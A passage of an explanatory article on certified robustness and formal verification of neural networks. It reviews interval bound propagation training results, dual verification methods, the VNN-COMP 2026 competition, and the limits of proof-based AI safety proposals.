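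Gowal and colleagues list the best verified error rates from earlier papers as 19.32% for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 comparison favors the new method a little, because the group's own verifier network had already reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller ε of 0.03. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, both methods reached 37.6%.

Gowal and colleagues computed the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures with an exact solver, which took up to ten minutes per image and fell back on an approximate method when time ran out. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the cruder interval bounds alone gave a verified error rate of 68.44%, compared with 67.96% from the solver. The solver verified only 48 more images out of 10,000. The two methods do not agree this closely for networks in general, so training must have produced the agreement, as it did in the toy network.

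At 2/255, the interval bounds matched the solver less closely. Intervals alone gave a verified error rate of 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%, a difference of 590 images. This is also the setting where IBP did worse than an earlier method, for which Wong and colleagues had reported 46.11%. When Gowal and colleagues retrained that method on their own networks, it only matched IBP, at 49.96%. Kohli and colleagues wrote in the post that IBP had lowered the provable error rate on CIFAR-10, but didn't mention this exception.

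The larger omission is that IBP training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassified half of them, three times as many as a normally trained network. On the shrunken ImageNet photographs it misclassified 84%. Gowal and colleagues could prove the network safe on about 6 in 100 of these photographs. This was still the first useful guarantee of its kind for ImageNet, where a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right on 1 image in 1,000. The result was an advance because it showed that the method could scale, but the classifier was too inaccurate to deploy.

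### Progress since 2019

Later researchers matched the CIFAR-10 result and improved on it slightly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, collected the published figures and retuned the main methods themselves. In terms of accuracy instead of error, the record at 8/255 looks like this:

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Verified accuracy |
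|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| IBP with better initialisation, Shi and colleagues (2021) | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, a specialised design | 54.84% | 40.39% |

For standard networks, seven years of work have added less than four percentage points, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled. Even the small differences between recent methods are doubtful, because repeated training runs of the same method had a standard deviation of up to half a point, and researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

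There has been much more progress at 2/255, where verified accuracy rose from about 50% in the DeepMind paper to 65.08% with AD-CERT, and ordinary accuracy from 70% to 79%. Most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP, co-developed by Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth from the original DeepMind group, replaces L_fit with the loss on an attacked image. SABR passes a smaller box, placed around an adversarial example, through the network. AD-CERT uses the interval loss and also trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unaltered image.

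These combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network meets the specification. That guarantee comes from running a verifier on the trained network.

In Melis and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, the student had lower ordinary accuracy than the teacher (53.69% versus 73.55%) and was 5 points less accurate under attack. However, its verified accuracy was 35.84%, while the teacher's was roughly zero. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often anyone attacks the system, and for a photo album it is a very bad one.

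Kaulen and colleagues object to quoting any single point on this trade-off, so they search for all the settings at which one kind of accuracy can rise only if the other falls. At 8/255, for example, plain IBP can gain 1.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy while losing only a quarter of a percentage point of verified accuracy. They also find that later researchers were wrong to drop the gradual change in κ, because IBP does better with more weight on ordinary classification and a longer transition.

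SortNet scores higher because its design prevents any logit from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct logit leads by more than 2ε, the image is safe, and there is no need to pass intervals through the layers. Extra training data also helps. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% verified accuracy at 8/255 after training on millions of artificial images, higher than any result in Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison.

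More data alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with limited rates of change, reports that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to verified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy it reports under attack, without proof, is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million artificial images.

### Why a loose bound can train better than a tight one

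The leading training methods for standard networks still use boxes, and methods built on tighter bounds have generally done worse. Kohli and colleagues expected the next advance to come from shapes tighter than boxes, which has mostly turned out to be wrong for training.

Melis and colleagues summarise two explanations. The first is that a tighter bound can jump when a weight changes slightly, whereas training relies on small steps having small, predictable effects. The interval bound in the toy network, 2w − 1.5, has no jumps and a constant slope. The second is that training on intervals, unlike training on other bounds, changes the network so that intervals lose less precision from layer to layer. A bound that is loose for an ordinary network can therefore be tight for a network trained on it.

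Neither explanation implies that looser bounds are always better. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter bound for the output. In Kaulen and colleagues' tests at 2/255, it reached 60.94% verified accuracy, against 55.99% for plain IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP was ahead by about one percentage point. Wong and colleagues' more elaborate bound had also done best at 2/255 in 2018. The quality of the bound may matter more at small ε because the network is under less pressure to adapt.

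### Larger models and text

The largest networks with guarantees of this kind limit how quickly their outputs can change as the input changes, instead of using intervals. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends that approach to image classifiers with a billion parameters, over 100 times the size of DeepMind's ImageNet network. But its guarantees hold only within a limit on the total change to an image (the square root of the summed squares), and the smallest limit it reports is 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than one step out of 255. The results are therefore not comparable with verified accuracy at ε = 8/255.

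Researchers have also applied interval training to text classifiers, though not to systems that write. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) covers networks that label documents, with the specification that swapping words for synonyms must not change the label. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a box can enclose a word and all its synonyms, and the usual rules for propagating bounds then apply. If each word in a 100-word document has five possible forms, the document has about 10⁷⁰ versions, which is too many to test, but one pass of the bounds covers them all.

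The networks in that work, such as LSTM and Mamba, carry a running summary through the document. Most chatbots instead use transformers, which repeatedly multiply one uncertain quantity by another, and this tends to widen intervals quickly. A chatbot also produces its answer one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so uncertainty about an early word carries over into everything after it.

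## Formal verification: proving that no violation exists

Interval bound propagation trains a network so that even a crude bound can prove it safe. Engineers also need to check existing networks, which were often trained without verification in mind. A verifier does this by searching for the largest violation F, or for an upper bound on it that is zero or less.

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces an input that breaks it. But finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, and on some networks the known methods take far too long. An incomplete verifier solves a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is always at least as bad as the true worst case. It is sound, meaning its proofs are always right, but it may fail to prove a true property. In early 2019 Qin and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand parameters for complete verifiers and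 several hundred thousand for incomplete ones. The DeepMind group worked mostly on incomplete verifiers.

### Attaching prices to the equations

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues published the group's main method in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), a year before the agenda. A network is a chain of equations, each of which determines the values in one layer from the values in the layer before. The maximum is hard to find because a choice in one layer affects every later layer. Instead of enforcing the equations, the method lets each value vary freely within its interval limits and adds a penalty to the objective for every equation that is violated. The penalty is the difference between the two sides of the equation, multiplied by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier.

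The toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how this works. Call the values entering its two units z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The specification is v = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.5 ≤ 0. With prices λ₁ and λ₂, the new objective is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.5 + λ₁(z₁ − x) + λ₂(z₂ + x).

Whenever the network really runs, both brackets are zero and the expression equals v. Its maximum over freely chosen x, z₁ and z₂ therefore can't be lower than the true maximum of v, whatever the prices are. Rearranging the terms gives

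[ReLU(z₁) + λ₁z₁] + [ReLU(z₂) + λ₂z₂] + (λ₂ − λ₁)x − 1.5.

Each part now contains only one variable, so the verifier can maximise the parts separately. For each unit it only has to try −1, 0 and 1, which are the ends of the range and the kink in ReLU. The objective for a large network also separates by layer and unit, so the verifier can solve many simple problems instead of a single very large one.

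With both multipliers at 0, each unit contributes 1 and the bound is +0.5, the same as the interval result. With both multipliers at −0.5, each unit contributes 0.5, the term in x disappears, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. This bound proves the property and equals the true maximum. Well-chosen multipliers therefore prove the property for the original network, whereas interval training had to shrink the network's weights to obtain a proof.

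The verifier can start with any values for the Lagrange multipliers and adjust them step by step to lower the bound. The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. It can also stop at any time with a valid bound. When both multipliers reach −0.3, the toy network's bound is −0.1, which is already enough for a proof. If they overshoot to −1, the bound returns to +0.5, which is loose but still valid.

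### A true property that the method cannot prove

Suppose both units compute ReLU(x), with outputs h₁ and h₂, and the specification is h₁ − h₂ − 0.25 ≤ 0. The outputs are always equal, so the left side is always −0.25. But the best upper bound that any choice of Lagrange multipliers can give is +0.25.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the optimal dual variables give the same bound as an earlier relaxation by Ruediger Ehlers, which replaces each ReLU with a triangle drawn around its graph. At x = 0, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The relaxation treats the two units separately, so it allows h₁ to be 0.5 while h₂ is 0.

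A complete verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at least 0. If x is positive, h₁ is x and h₂ is at least x. In both cases, h₁ − h₂ is at most 0. This technique, called branch and bound, needed only two cases here, but 100 undecided units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Whether the technique is practical depends on how many of them the verifier has to examine.

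Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers with smooth units in place of ReLU, allowing 300 seconds per problem. For pixel changes of up to about two steps out of 255, the proven bounds nearly matched the results of the best attacks. A rival method gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. Dvijotham and colleagues also obtained useful bounds for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, though they called its quality "rather poor". Other groups had proved robustness to much larger changes on MNIST, but only for networks they had trained to suit their bounds.

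### Labels, sums and pendulums

Most verification research at the time concerned one property, that a small change to an image must not change its label. Qin and colleagues extended the relaxations to specifications that depend on what the labels mean or on what happens to the output afterwards.

The specification for label meaning uses distances between CIFAR-10 labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A truck is at distance 0 from an automobile, 0.21 from a ship and 0.28 from a cat. The average distance from the true label, weighted by the probability the network gives each label, must be at most 0.23. Any two vehicles or any two animals are at most 0.22 apart, and a vehicle and an animal are at least 0.26 apart, so the specification allows any confusion within either group.

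However, a network can satisfy this formula and still misclassify an image. If it gives a picture of a truck an 80% probability of being a cat and a 20% probability of being a truck, the average distance is 0.224, which meets the specification even though the network classifies the picture as a cat.

The probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits, so the specification is not a linear function of the network's output. Qin and colleagues bounded each exponential curve with a straight line above and several tangents below, giving a problem that a standard solver can handle. Verification took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters. For every ε up to 6/255, the share of images they proved safe was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which no attack succeeded.

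The second specification required a program that adds two handwritten digits to keep its expected error at or below 1 when both images changed slightly. The gap between proof and attack was under 1.5 points for perturbations of 2/255 but about 13 points for 6/255. An appendix gives larger gaps for the same task, 4.2 and 19.9 points. The calculation multiplies the probabilities for the two digits, and Qin and colleagues suspected that these products loosened the relaxation. With four digits the gap at 6/255 was 51.8 points, so the method would be of little use for longer sums.

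The third specification was the 2019 post's rule that a model of a damped pendulum must never predict a gain in energy. The energy is

E = m · g · height + ½ · m · l² · ω²,

where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity, l the length and ω the angular velocity. The network had only 120 parameters and predicted the pendulum's state a tenth of a second ahead. Three numbers describe that state, so Qin and colleagues could compare their proofs with a nearly exhaustive check of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the check found no violation around 73.98% of the test states, and the proofs covered 70.00%. At 0.06 the gap had grown to 22.05 points. The proofs took about a tenth of the time, and this advantage would grow with the number of variables, since a grid quickly becomes impossibly large.

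Qin and colleagues then asked whether a network that satisfies the specification more often is also better at its task. They trained model B only to predict the next state and model A with an extra penalty for getting the energy wrong. At a radius of 0.06, they could verify 64.16% of test states for A and 34.53% for B. (The network they compared with the exhaustive check can't have been A, because a gap of 22.05 points limits its verified share to about 52%.)

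On ordinary test data, B was slightly better, with an average error of 0.054 against A's 0.072. But when each model had to predict 200 steps in a row, using its own output as the next input, A followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while B kept swinging. Verification therefore ranked the two simulators correctly, and the usual test did not. This is good evidence that average one-step error can hide an important fault. It is weaker evidence for verification in particular, because running the models for 200 steps also exposed the fault and took much less computation.

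### Public tools and the 2026 competition

Many current verifiers pass straight-line bounds through the network instead of fixed limits. In the original toy network, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that v is at most −0.5, the same result that the best Lagrange multipliers gave. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and uses multipliers again to enforce the conditions that define each case.

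Splitting is simple for ReLU, which is straight on either side of 0. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to curved functions and to multiplication. The method calculates in advance where a split tightens the bounds most for each kind of function, and stores the results in a table. On one network built from sine functions, this raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60%. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, a publicly available verifier.

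The public tools that DeepMind hoped for in its post now largely exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools, using common file formats for networks and specifications. The main track contained 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

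The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Kohli and colleagues had hoped that AI would help with verification, but they were thinking of learned models that predict failures rather than AI that writes the verifier.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
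|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Classifying sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

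Verification tools have become much faster at the collision-avoidance queries. When researchers first ran these queries in 2017, some took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 queries allowed only one pixel to change. α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 queries undecided on much smaller networks trained with MTL-IBP, which Kaulen had chosen partly because they were hard. Verification tools have also become easier to use. Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool that runs a standard attack and then computes simple bounds. It settled 46% of the main track.

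DeepMind's hope for broader specifications has only partly come true. The competition now includes limits on power grids, predictions of when aircraft parts will wear out, and the stability of controllers. But many of the image tasks still involve checking whether a small change to each pixel can alter the label.

The specification language was itself an obstacle. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complained that a one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines to write out, and that a specification could refer to only one network. A new version of the language, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear formulas. Every task in the main track already had a version in the new language.

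A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN once, for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can verify.

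Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail in the running program.

### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers were among the competition's smaller networks, yet α,β-CROWN could not resolve 77 of the 200 queries about them. The task's designers had already simplified them to two or three layers, and the networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers had also removed images that were easy to attack or easy to prove safe, so the 123 resolved queries don't show how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. A faulty verifier that called everything safe might get the same score, since the task contains few if any known violations, and the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other tasks.

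For text, the competition used small classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. α,β-CROWN resolved every verification query, but the proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter classifiers, not the language model that first turns each sentence into 30 numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next word when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the check succeeded for 40% of the samples. However, the method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. They settled on 2 because attacks and random sampling then found no false guarantees in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model, whereas a factor of 1.5 had produced some. The guarantees therefore depend on careful testing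 and are not proofs in the sense used by the DeepMind group.

GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main families of verification methods as "so far applicable only to small networks", but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even then, a guarantee that the next word stays the same would reveal little about whether a long answer is honest or safe.

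### Can proof make AI safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless made proof central to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, their 2024 proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee could limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. Proof is attractive because it covers situations nobody thought to test, which matters most for systems whose failures would be rare and catastrophic.

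The drone task in the competition is a small working example. Its specification requires the controller to keep the drone stable, and its world model is a neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. These proofs are about the network, so they no longer apply if a gust of wind or a damaged rotor makes the real drone behave differently.

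Shah's 2019 objection that nobody can formally write down the constraints for advanced AI applies to this proposal. So does the doubt about modelling rush-hour traffic that Seshia, who helped write the proposal, raised in 2016. Cordeiro and colleagues, who want verification to succeed, add that a network is usually one component of a larger program, so a proof about the network doesn't cover the whole program.

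Defenders can reply that engineers have always relied on simplified models, and that a guarantee with stated assumptions is better than none. They can also point to progress on the last objection. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle, a language that lets a proof about a network be used in a larger proof about the system around it.

This reply is convincing for a drone or an aircraft controller, where physics supplies most of the world model and engineers can measure its error. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. Faster verifiers would not remove that difficulty. AI may help to write world models and specifications, as it helped to write Vibecheck. But people can test a verifier against known answers, and they have no comparable answers for testing a formula meant to define harm.
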